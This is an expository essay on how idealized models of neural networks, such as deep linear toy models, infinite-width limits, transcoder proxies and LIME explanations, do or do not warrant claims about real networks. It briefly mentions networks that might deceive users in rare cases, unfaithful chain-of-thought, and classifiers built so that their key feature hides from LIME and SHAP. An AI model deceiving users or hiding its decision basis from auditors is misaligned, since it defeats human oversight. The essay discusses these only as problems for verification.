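# What idealized models of neural networks can and cannot warrant about their behavior

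## What a simplified description of a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers, and the finished function may recognize photographs, play Go or write text. Researchers who want to explain or predict a network's behavior nearly always work with something simpler. It might be a small network they can solve on paper, an imaginary one of infinite size, a curve fitted to measurements, or a copy of the real network with some parts replaced by more readable ones.

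Many of these descriptions contain statements that the researchers know to be false. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization, and they call the real system the target. The word "model" can cause confusion because engineers use it for the network itself, while philosophers use it for the description. There are several kinds of idealization, and researchers intend to remove some later and keep others. Both raise the question of warrant, which is what claims about the target the description justifies when parts of it are false.

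### Weights, layers and training

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose graph is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out toward 1 and −1. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The number of neurons in a layer is its width. The weights and biases together are the parameters, written θ, and the whole network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x.

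Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a score to every possible next token. Most of them are transformers, which combine blocks of ordinary neurons with attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how much each earlier position matters to the current one, then adds a mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things.

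Training starts from random parameters. Engineers choose a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and outputs θx, and its only training example has input x = 1 and answer 3. With the loss ½(θ − 3)², the gradient is θ − 3. Starting at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.3, then to 0.57, and approaches 3 in ever smaller steps. Real training adjusts billions of parameters at once in this way, without anyone choosing their final values.

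### Having every number

Anyone with enough disk space can download all the parameters of a very capable network. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 for free. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. A researcher who has the weights can record every activation on any input. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accordingly say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity".

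Researchers have long complained that a complete description of a neural network falls short of understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code, which people do understand, can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Once trained, the network is completely described by its millions of weights and its elementary operations, yet nobody the two researchers knew felt able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, similarly wrote that we fully know how a trained network computes its function, but that it is unclear why it computes that function rather than another.

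For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Anyone with the raw weights can run the network and see its answer, but each run shows its behavior on only one input, and people usually care about a whole class of inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether such a short statement exists. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules, and nobody has found a similar list for Go. Networks that classify photographs are hard to shrink below roughly 100,000 free parameters, and the shrunken versions are no easier to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is because the world is full of peculiarities. A network that recognizes balloons,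 for example, has to store facts about balloons that no theory could derive.

Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful, and they compare such descriptions to the ideal gas law, which describes a real parcel of gas without following any molecule. Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to that comparison in the case of brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A short law for how fast the loss falls only has to get the loss right, so it need not contain anything about balloons. The loss is its observable, the measurable behavior that the description is supposed to preserve. An account of how one network recognizes balloons is harder to produce because it does have to include something about balloons.

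### Four sorts of simplified description

**Solvable toy models.** A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear activation function in each neuron, which reduces it to a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x. It can only compute linear functions of its input, so it is too limited for tasks like recognizing cats. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights multiply one another.

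The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and an output abx that should come to sx. Start the weights equal and small, take very small steps, and write u for the product ab. Gradient descent on the loss ½(s − u)² then gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows at a rate of about 2s, so the network learns a strong component of the task before a weak one. Starting from u = 0.001, a component with s = 3 reaches half its final value at about t = 1.3, and one with s = 1 does so at about t = 3.5. Simon and colleagues credit the general result to 2014 work by Saxe and colleagues. If the starting weights are suitably aligned and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the full matrix problem splits into separate equations of this kind, and the network learns the strongest input–output correlations first. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before complicated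 ones. Researchers can use the toy model to decide what to look for in those networks, but the value t = 1.3 applies only to the toy model.

Theorists can also take a limit in which some quantity goes to infinity. They most often choose the width, because the effects of individual neurons then average out and the mathematics becomes tractable. Roberts and Yaida call the strict infinite-width limit "unphysical" and use it as a starting point for corrections.

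**Empirical laws.** Sometimes researchers measure networks and find a regular curve. The best-known example is the scaling law, which says that within one family of architectures, the loss on held-out data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computation used in training. If the loss were proportional to size raised to the power −0.1 (an exponent chosen for illustration), each tenfold increase in size would lower the loss by about 21%. Such a law makes no assumptions about the network's internals, so it contains no false ones, but nobody knows in advance where the curve will stop holding. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the architecture.

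**Proxies for a trained network.** Researchers build a proxy to stand in for one particular trained network in a form they can understand. Toy models, limits and scaling laws mostly concern training, or many networks at once.

Many proxies rely on a sparse autoencoder or a variant of one. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that reconstructs another network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one matches a recognizable concept. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues recount that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

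A transcoder is a simplified model trained to imitate what a block of neurons does to its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version of it on an 18-layer language model and substituted it for the model's ordinary neurons, leaving the attention heads unchanged. The largest of these "replacement models" agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of a set of test prompts. This agreement measures faithfulness, which is how closely a simplified model matches the original on stated inputs. The figure is better than it looks because the team excluded easy cases, keeping only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

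After identifying features, researchers look for circuits. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines a circuit roughly as a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that supports a specific computation. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model a made-up name, "National Digital Analytics Group", and the first letter of its acronym, N, to complete. They found three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The paths lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and from there to the output "DAG".

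### A description has a range

One of the simplest idealizations is to replace the curve tanh(x) with the straight line x. Doing this at every neuron of a tanh network produces a deep linear network.

| Input x | tanh(x) | Error of using x | Error after adding the next term, −x³/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.9640 | 1.04 | 1.63 |

At x = 0.1, the straight line is off by a third of one percent. At x = 2, the error is larger than the true value. The last column shows the effect of adding the next term of the series for tanh. At x = 0.1, the extra term reduces the error by a factor of about 250. At x = 2, it increases the error, and further terms don't help because the series converges only for x between about −1.57 and 1.57.

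"x is a good approximation to tanh(x)" is neither true nor false until someone states an input range and a tolerance. For an error below 0.01, x has to stay within about 0.31 of zero. Whether a neuron's inputs stay in that range depends on the network and its data, and can't be determined from the formula.

Much larger descriptions have the same limitation. Roberts and Yaida expand a whole network around its starting parameters, and they need more terms the further training moves the parameters from that start. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a version of their proxy built for a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and add back the transcoder's errors as a fixed correction, so the proxy's outputs match the original's exactly. The match holds only on that prompt because the corrections are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same construction.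 An exact match can also leave much of the computation unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that, for the best of four transcoder designs, about 62% of the influence from the input tokens to the output avoids the correction terms, averaged over 100 prompts. The other 38% or so involves corrections that nobody has interpreted.

### What people claim on the strength of them

The least demanding claim concerns the average behavior of many networks. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same recipe produce different networks, and a theory can describe the whole population of them. Simon and colleagues say that the theory they have in mind favors accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. A claim about the average is fairly easy to check by training many networks and comparing their average behavior with the prediction. Claims about the mechanism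 inside one network, its behavior on new inputs, or the absence of a rare behavior all need evidence that an accurate average doesn't provide.

Agreement on outputs can't settle which mechanism a network uses, because two networks can give identical outputs by different internal routes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore push the original network's activations in the direction of one feature and check whether other features, and the output, shift as the proxy predicts. Mostly they did, at least qualitatively, with some deviations. Even a successful intervention may have found only one of several pathways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, puts incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic explanations.

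A claim about new inputs faces the same problem as the tanh approximation. Tests at x = 0.1, however many, do not show whether the approximation holds at x = 2, so the claim needs separate support. Knowing the mechanism may provide that support, but it isn't required. Showing that the inputs always stay small would also be enough.

The hardest claim to support is that a network never does some rare thing, such as deceiving its user under unusual circumstances. A single counterexample refutes it. An average can't help much, because a behavior that occurs on one input in a million barely changes it. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence is among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis. But an incomplete mechanistic account is weak evidence of absence, because the part of the computation it leaves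 out could produce the behavior.

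## Deciding what kind of simplification it is and what claim it can carry

Replacing tanh(x) with x introduces an error at every input except zero, and whether the error matters depends on the input. Physicists have relied on false simplifications like this since the seventeenth century, and philosophers of science classify them largely by the scientist's reason for introducing them. The reason affects warrant because it affects what the scientist is claiming. Someone who leaves out air resistance on the grounds that it makes no difference needs evidence for that claim, which someone who leaves it out because the equation is too hard to solve has not made.

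### Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization

Ernan McMullin's article "Galilean Idealization" (1985) takes its name from Galileo, who worked out how bodies fall by setting air resistance aside and allowing for it separately. A Galilean idealization is a distortion that scientists introduce to make calculation easier and expect to remove later, step by step. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022) describes McMullin's distinction between construct idealization, in which the scientist simplifies the description, and causal idealization, in which the scientist simplifies the situation, for instance by pumping the air out of a chamber before dropping a feather. Neural network researchers use construct idealization when they write linear equations for nonlinear networks, and causal idealization when they train real networks on artificial data that contain only one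 or two patterns.

One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed, as if it were infinitely heavy, and ignored relativity. Letting the nucleus move multiplies every predicted energy by 1/(1 + m/M), where m is the electron's mass and M is the nucleus's. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the correction is about 0.05%. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. The revised theory predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, a splitting of its lines that Bohr's model did not predict, and it reduces to Bohr's model when the electron moves slowly compared with light. According to *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026), this justified using Bohr's model because it showed that the model's results did not essentially depend on the assumption Sommerfeld removed.

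Restoring what was left out therefore supports a limited claim, that the simplified model gives roughly the right numbers wherever the corrections are small. McMullin argued for a stronger claim, that if a model keeps improving as scientists add detail, it must have captured something of the target's real structure. Bakshi finds this "a cheap way out". The objection is strong when the added terms can take any value, because a flexible enough correction will repair any model. McMullin ruled out ad hoc corrections for this reason. The correction for the moving nucleus isn't ad hoc, because the two masses come from other measurements and nobody could tune them to fix Bohr's predicted spectrum.

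The correction terms that Ameisen and colleagues add to their single-prompt proxies are different. They would make a proxy's outputs match the original model's however bad the transcoder was, so the match doesn't provide McMullin's kind of support for the part of the proxy that people interpret.

Philosophers still dispute whether scientists must remove their idealizations at all. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) keeps the Galilean kind and adds two others, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's *Idealization* (2014) stresses that each kind has its own justification.

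In minimalist idealization, the scientist keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and does not plan to add the rest. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens to explain why this is justified. Physicists can derive a more accurate equation with as many correction terms for the interactions as they like. At low pressure and high temperature these terms are negligible, so the law distorts only what makes no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. At high pressure the terms matter and the law fails. Within its range, the law supports a claim about what the pressure depends on and what physicists can ignore, which is stronger than the claim that its predictions are roughly accurate.

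McMullin used the same gas law as an example of a model to which scientists later add detail. The kind of idealization therefore depends on what theLAW's user intends and asserts, not on the equation alone. When Roberts and Yaida take an infinitely wide network as the starting point for corrections, their idealization is Galilean. A theorist who uses the same network to explain why real networks generalize, and says their finite width is irrelevant, is making a minimalist claim. That theorist has to show that finite width makes no difference to generalization, which a record of convenient calculations doesn't establish.

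Weisberg's remaining kind is multiple-models idealization. Chemists describe molecules with both valence bond models and molecular orbital models, although the two make incompatible assumptions. They accept several models with different strengths because no single one can be as accurate, general and simple as they would like. This justifies using each model for the questions it handles well, but not picking one and calling it the mechanism. Agreement among the models can also support a result, provided the result doesn't come from a mistake they all share.

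The list may be incomplete. In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) argue that the list doesn't cover highly idealized models such as the Hawk-Dove game, a two-strategy model of animal conflict, and they propose a fourth kind for them.

### An inexact description or a different system

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) draws a separate distinction based on what a description refers to. Norton calls an inexact description of the target an approximation and reserves "idealization" for a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. That is narrower than the sense used so far, deliberate falsehood, so "stand-in system" will replace Norton's term here.

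Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction, its speed v obeys

dv/dt = g − kv

and, starting from rest,

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Keeping only the first term, v = gt, gives an approximation. The same formula is exactly true of a body falling in a vacuum, which is a stand-in system. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, the speed it gives is about 5% too high after one second and 27% too high after five, under either interpretation. But the stand-in also has properties that the real body lacks. For example, it accelerates forever, whereas the real body's speed levels off at g/k, or 98 metres per second. Anyone who introduces a stand-in therefore has to say which of its properties are meant to apply to the real system.

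Keeping a stand-in's formula and dropping the system it describes always gives an approximation, but an approximation can't always be turned into a stand-in. For example, biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria by n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), which is slightly wrong because the number of bacteria must be whole. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but for an infinite colony the law reduces to "infinity = infinity".

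Norton shows how this can go wrong using the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes. The first is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with a hemisphere at each end, and its size is the length of the cylindrical part. The second is a sphere, and its size is its radius. The third is an ellipsoid that starts as a sphere of radius 1 and stretches in one direction only, and its size is half its length.

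| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 1,000 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio of the limiting shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.118 | 2.001 | 2 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Sphere | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0 | No limiting shape |
| Ellipsoid | 2.367 | 2.356 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |

A capsule of radius 1 with a cylindrical part of length a has area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 2 as a grows. The infinite cylinder of the same radius also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a long capsule.

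A sphere's ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. No infinite sphere exists to have a ratio of zero, because a sphere is the set of points at one distance from a center, and no point is infinitely far from it. Zero is still a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres.

The ellipsoid is the troublesome case because its limiting shape exists but has the wrong ratio of surface area to volume. As the ellipsoid gets longer, any fixed stretch around its middle gets closer to a straight tube, so the limiting shape is an infinite cylinder. But however long the ellipsoid is, about 13% of its length is thinner than half its greatest width, and thin parts have a lot of surface for their volume. The cylinder has no such taper, so its ratio is about 15% too low for every very long ellipsoid, while the limit of the ellipsoids' ratios, 2.356, is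 almost exactly right.

Norton gives a more extreme example from physics. An infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, which violates energy conservation, even though every finite chain conserves energy.

Similarly, a theorist may calculate that the average test error of networks of width n approaches 4% as n grows. That is a claim about large finite networks, and it holds whether or not an infinite network makes sense. But to infer that very wide networks nearly have a property because the infinitely wide network has it, the theorist must also show that the property in finite networks approaches its value in the infinite one, as the capsule's ratio does and the ellipsoid's does not.

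### When a false explanation gives understanding

A bank that refuses a loan based on a neural network's output may owe the applicant a reason, and a common way to supply one is to build a simpler model of the network. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations of "black box" systems "must be wrong", and that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original on every input would make the original unnecessary. Babic and colleagues went further in 2021 and called the result "ersatz understanding", because the reasons offered need not be the ones behind the decision.

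*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) defends these explanations as idealized models. Its test case is LIME, a 2016 method that explains one decision at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by graying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original network on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The features with large coefficients become the explanation.

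Fleisher agrees with critics that LIME's linear model computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, but argues that these two facts together don't rule out a significant degree of understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gives wrong numbers outside its range, yet a student who learns it understands gases better than before. On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and they can use that information.

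One of LIME's early successes meets that standard. A classifier could tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and LIME's output showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. Developers who know this can predict that a husky in snow may be labeled a wolf, and they can collect better photographs. The output doesn't show how the network detects snow, but developers don't need to know that for either task.

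Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood in a model is an idealization rather than a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to understand, it marks factors that make no difference by setting them to zero, and it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. A model of food sharing among vampire bats shows the third sign. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is known to be false of bats, but the assumption removes other influences and isolates the effect of reciprocal sharing. Fleisher adds that the signs can mislead, and that they count only if the model already succeeds in ordinary ways, such as prediction.

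A physicist who uses the ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero and can show that the correction terms are tiny. When LIME's fitting procedure gives a feature a coefficient of zero, someone still has to check whether the network ignores that feature. The analogy with the gas law defeats the general argument that a false explanation can't give understanding, but it leaves open whether a given LIME explanation does.

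Sullivan observes that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at but does not ask whether they succeed. To address that question, Sullivan sets out a procedure with four stages. First, the researcher names the purpose of the explanation. Second, the researcher identifies the practice of idealization it belongs to and the justification for that practice. Third, the researcher turns the standards of the practice into rules that an experiment can test. Last, the researcher checks that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

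Sullivan treats LIME as minimalist idealization and considers three rules for testing it. The "map" rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the network on every input. The "elimination" rule requires that removing any set of the features marked irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged. The "prob" rule relaxes either requirement so that it need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

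Map compares only outputs, so passing it can't establish the reasons for a decision. Elimination is closer to what people want from an explanation, but it has to hold for any set of supposedly irrelevant features, not just for each one separately. Suppose a network approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so a method that varies one feature at a time marks both as irrelevant, even though removing both turns the approval into a refusal. A thorough test therefore has to try combinations, and 20 supposedly irrelevant features have about a million of them.

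By these rules the popular methods do poorly. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the network about 85% of the time and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but there was indirect evidence from 2020, when Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose most important feature stayed hidden from both LIME and SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide credit among features. Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as in multiple-models idealization. But in the same experiments, although attacks designed against LIME failed against SHAP, those designed against SHAP also worked on LIME, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

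Whether a simplification is acceptable can depend on its purpose, even when the falsehood stays the same. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Suppose an applicant's gender made the biggest difference to a network's refusal of a loan, but paying off a debt would also have reversed it. "Pay off the debt" may be sound advice, but it hides the main reason if it is offered as an explanation of the refusal. Sullivan accepts the omission if the applicant knows that they are getting advice and not an explanation. The advised change must work in the world as well as in the network. A method that treats income and debt as independent may describe a network that does the same, and still recommend something no real person could do.

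Sullivan's example of a failed idealization outside AI is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This shifted blame from highways to farms, and the modelers later removed the cutoff. Such a cutoff could be harmless for estimating pollution beside a road, but people were using the model to divide responsibility for the pollution, which the cutoff distorted.

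Rudin is right, then, that a simpler explanation of a black box has to be false somewhere. This objection is decisive when the explanation is false about what someone wants to know, and Rudin's advice to use a readable model is hard to fault where one performs equally well. For tasks such as translation, readable models are generally much less accurate, so developers use black boxes and have to find out where their explanations are false.

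### Sorting a simplification

Most simplifications can be sorted by asking what the researcher changed, why, whether anyone intends to undo the change, and which observable it should preserve. People often leave the observable vague. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes naming both the part of machine learning to be explained and the part used to explain it. Using the finished weights to explain one output is a different task from using the training procedure to explain why a network generalizes, and a simplified model may be good enough for one task but useless for the other.

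**A linearized network.** Here the researcher keeps only the first-order effect of moving the parameters away from their starting values θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient is with respect to the parameters, so the output can still be a complicated function of the input x. Researchers make this change because training then becomes linear regression, which they know how to solve. They can restore the second-order and higher terms, so the idealization is Galilean.

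The earlier network with two weights shows why the observable matters. If both weights start at a₀, the real network follows du/dt = 2u(s − u), while the linearized network follows du/dt = 2a₀²(s − u) because linearizing fixes the coefficient 2u at its starting value. The table gives the time each network takes to close half the gap between its starting output and s.

| Starting output a₀² | Goal s | Real network | Linearized network |
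|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.337 | 0.347 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.33 | 347 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.45 | 347 |

In every row both networks eventually reach the right answer, so linearization preserves the final output on the training example. It gets the speed of learning right only in the first row, where the weights hardly have to move, and is wrong by a factor of 100 or more in the others. It also loses the order of learning. The real network learns the strong component before the weak one, while the linearized network learns both at the same rate.

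Norton's distinction applies here too. The linearized network trained on its own is a stand-in system, and it ends at 3 when s = 3. The linear formula can also be used to approximate the real network. It gives 0.11 when evaluated at the weights the real network reached, which are both about 1.73. A paper that reports agreement between a network and its linearization should state which comparison it made.

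**A toy network.** The two-weight network is a toy version of a deep one. It leaves out the nonlinear activation functions, nearly all the weights and the complexity of real data, partly for convenience and, more interestingly, to isolate the effect of weights multiplying one another. The idealization is minimalist because nobody plans to add a language model's other parts back into it. The observable is the order in which the network learns.

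The equations alone establish that multiplying weights is enough to produce strong-first learning, without a nonlinear activation. The linearized version serves as an elimination test within the toy model, because it removes the multiplication and the ordering disappears. The claim that large networks learn in this order for the same reason needs further evidence that the parts left out of the model don't affect the order, which Batterman and Rice also require of a minimal model. A single-layer linear model can also learn some things sooner than others if its inputs vary more in some directions, so seeing the order in a large network doesn't identify the cause.

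**A projection onto a few directions.** A layer of 4,000 neurons produces a list h of 4,000 activations for each input. A researcher may pick ten directions in the space of activations, keep only the part of h that lies along them, written Ph, and discard the remainder, h − Ph. If the purpose is only to draw a picture, the projection needs to preserve only the pattern visible in the picture. Often the researcher wants to claim that the network's behavior depends on those ten directions. That claim is minimalist, and the observable the projection must preserve is the network's output.

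Researchers commonly project activations onto the directions along which they vary most and report the share of the variance retained. That share doesn't measure how well the projection preserves the network's output. For example, suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, with variances 100 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. Projecting onto the first keeps 99% of the variance but removes all the information that reaches the output.

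This idealization is unusually easy to test because the remainder is still in the computer's memory. The researcher replaces h with Ph, runs the rest of the network and compares its outputs with the original ones. If they agree, the network can produce those outputs on those inputs without the other 3,990 dimensions. If they disagree, the ten directions may still describe the activations well, but they don't account for the behavior.

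## Checking an infinite-width model against finite networks

A researcher who projects a 4,000-dimensional layer onto ten directions can restore the other 3,990 and see what changes. An infinite-width model can't be checked this way because nobody can run an infinitely wide network. Researchers can only compare the model with finite networks, by calculation or by training them. Philosophers call this kind of check de-idealization, and they disagree about whether scientists can do it and whether they need to.

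### The dispute over de-idealization

Potochnik (2014), in *Idealization and the Limits of Science*, calls idealizations "rampant and unchecked". Scientists make little effort to remove them or control their influence, and Potochnik doesn't see this as negligence. On Potochnik's account, the ultimate epistemic aim of science is understanding, and giving up some truth can further it.

In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) doubt that modelers can simply reverse an idealization. Their examples come from economics. An economist who wants to add back the causes a model omits may not be able to list them all. The causes may also depend on one another, so adding one changes what is already in the model, and the economist then has to rebuild it.

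In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice (2018) raises the more radical objection that some good idealized models can't be divided, as many philosophers assume, into an accurate part that explains and a false part that concerns only irrelevant details. Rice's example is a model of fluids in which point particles sit on a hexagonal grid, move in one of six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. With enough particles, it reproduces much of the large-scale behavior of real fluids. But real fluids have no grid, no point particles and no such collision rule, so the model has no accurate part to separate from the rest. Rice justifies such models by universality, the fact that systems with different details can share the same large-scale behavior.

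Luo and Chua concede that nobody can restore a complete description of the world. They ask a model's user only to show that the idealized model is close, in the respects the user cares about, to something more realistic, which may also be an idealization. They describe three ways to show this closeness.

One way to check an idealized model is to vary a parameter within a single family of models. The van der Waals equation for gases has one constant for the attraction between molecules and another for their volume, and setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore calculate how wrong the ideal law is for a given gas.

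Another way to check whether a result depends on an idealization is to compare models that can't be turned into each other by changing a parameter such as width. Early descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the singularities in them came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to prove that singularities occur under general conditions, without assuming the symmetry.

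The last check is to refine a model repeatedly and see whether its predictions converge on measurements. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, but Alexis Clairaut got the rest by extending the same calculation to the next order. Physicists also kept refining Bohr's model of the atom, but some discrepancies remained, which was a major reason they abandoned it.

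For neural networks, Luo and Chua have the stronger argument, mainly because the checks are easy to run. Anyone can train networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and look for a trend. But Knuuttila and Morgan's warning also applies, because a researcher who changes the width must also decide how to rescale the weights and the learning rate, and that decision matters more than the width.

### Two limits of one network

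Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = N^(−p) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here φ is the activation function, wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's incoming weights, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. All the weights start out random, with mean zero and typical size 1. The factor N^(−p) keeps the sum from growing without bound as N increases. Theorists have studied both p = ½, which divides the sum by √N, and p = 1, which divides it by N.

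The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of order N^(−p). Suppose training moves every weight by about δ, each in the direction that helps. The N contributions then add up, and the output changes by about

N × N^(−p) × δ = N^(1−p) δ

To fit the data, the output has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so δ must be about N^(p−1). With 1/√N scaling, each weight moves by about 1/√N, and with 1/N scaling it moves by an amount of order one, however wide the network is.

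In the first case the activations of the hidden neurons barely change, and the output changes only because a great many tiny movements add up. The linearized network of the previous section then becomes an accurate description. Its behavior depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

where the gradients are with respect to the parameters. The kernel measures how much a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. In the infinite-width limit it keeps its starting value throughout training, so the network learns by regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Theorists call this the lazy regime. With 1/N scaling the kernel changes as the network learns, and they speak of the rich or feature-learning regime. Because the term "mean field" has several uses in this literature, "feature-learning limit" will do here for the infinite-width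 version.

We can calculate the difference exactly in a small case where φ(z) = z and the only training example has input 1 and answer 1. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, with aᵢ and wᵢ equal in half the neurons and opposite in the other half, so the output starts at zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights in the first half all grow in magnitude by the same factor g, and those in the second half shrink by it. The output is then N^(−p) × (N/2) × (g² − 1/g²), and setting this to 1 gives g.

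| Width N | Growth of weights, 1/√N scaling | Change in kernel, 1/√N scaling | Growth of weights, 1/N scaling | Change in kernel, 1/N scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 55% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 55% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% | 55% | 41% |

All of these networks fit the example perfectly, and they converge under both scalings as the width grows. A check of whether wide networks approach an infinite-width limit would therefore succeed with either scaling. But features are frozen in one limit and not in the other, so "an infinitely wide network" is an incomplete description unless the scaling is specified. The same ambiguity affects depth. Simon and colleagues report that multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth leads transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit matters more.

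The two regimes also appear at a single finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, who introduced the word "lazy". They train a 200-neuron network to imitate a three-neuron "teacher" network on two-dimensional inputs. The output is (α/200) times the sum over neurons, and only the multiplier α differs between runs. With α = 0.1, the weights grow a great deal and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

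A multiplier of √200, or about 14, turns this formula into 1/√N scaling, so α = 30 is well within the lazy regime. In the solvable example, the weights grow by 1.7% with a multiplier of 30 and by a factor of about 4.5 with a multiplier of 0.1.

The experiment shows why the great width of modern networks, which people sometimes cite to justify kernel theory, isn't enough. They need to know how much the particular network changed during training. They can measure this by comparing its hidden activations on the same inputs, or its kernel, before and after training. Researchers still argue about what "feature learning" means, but according to Simon and colleagues they agree that it requires at least a change in those activations.

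### What each limit gets right and wrong

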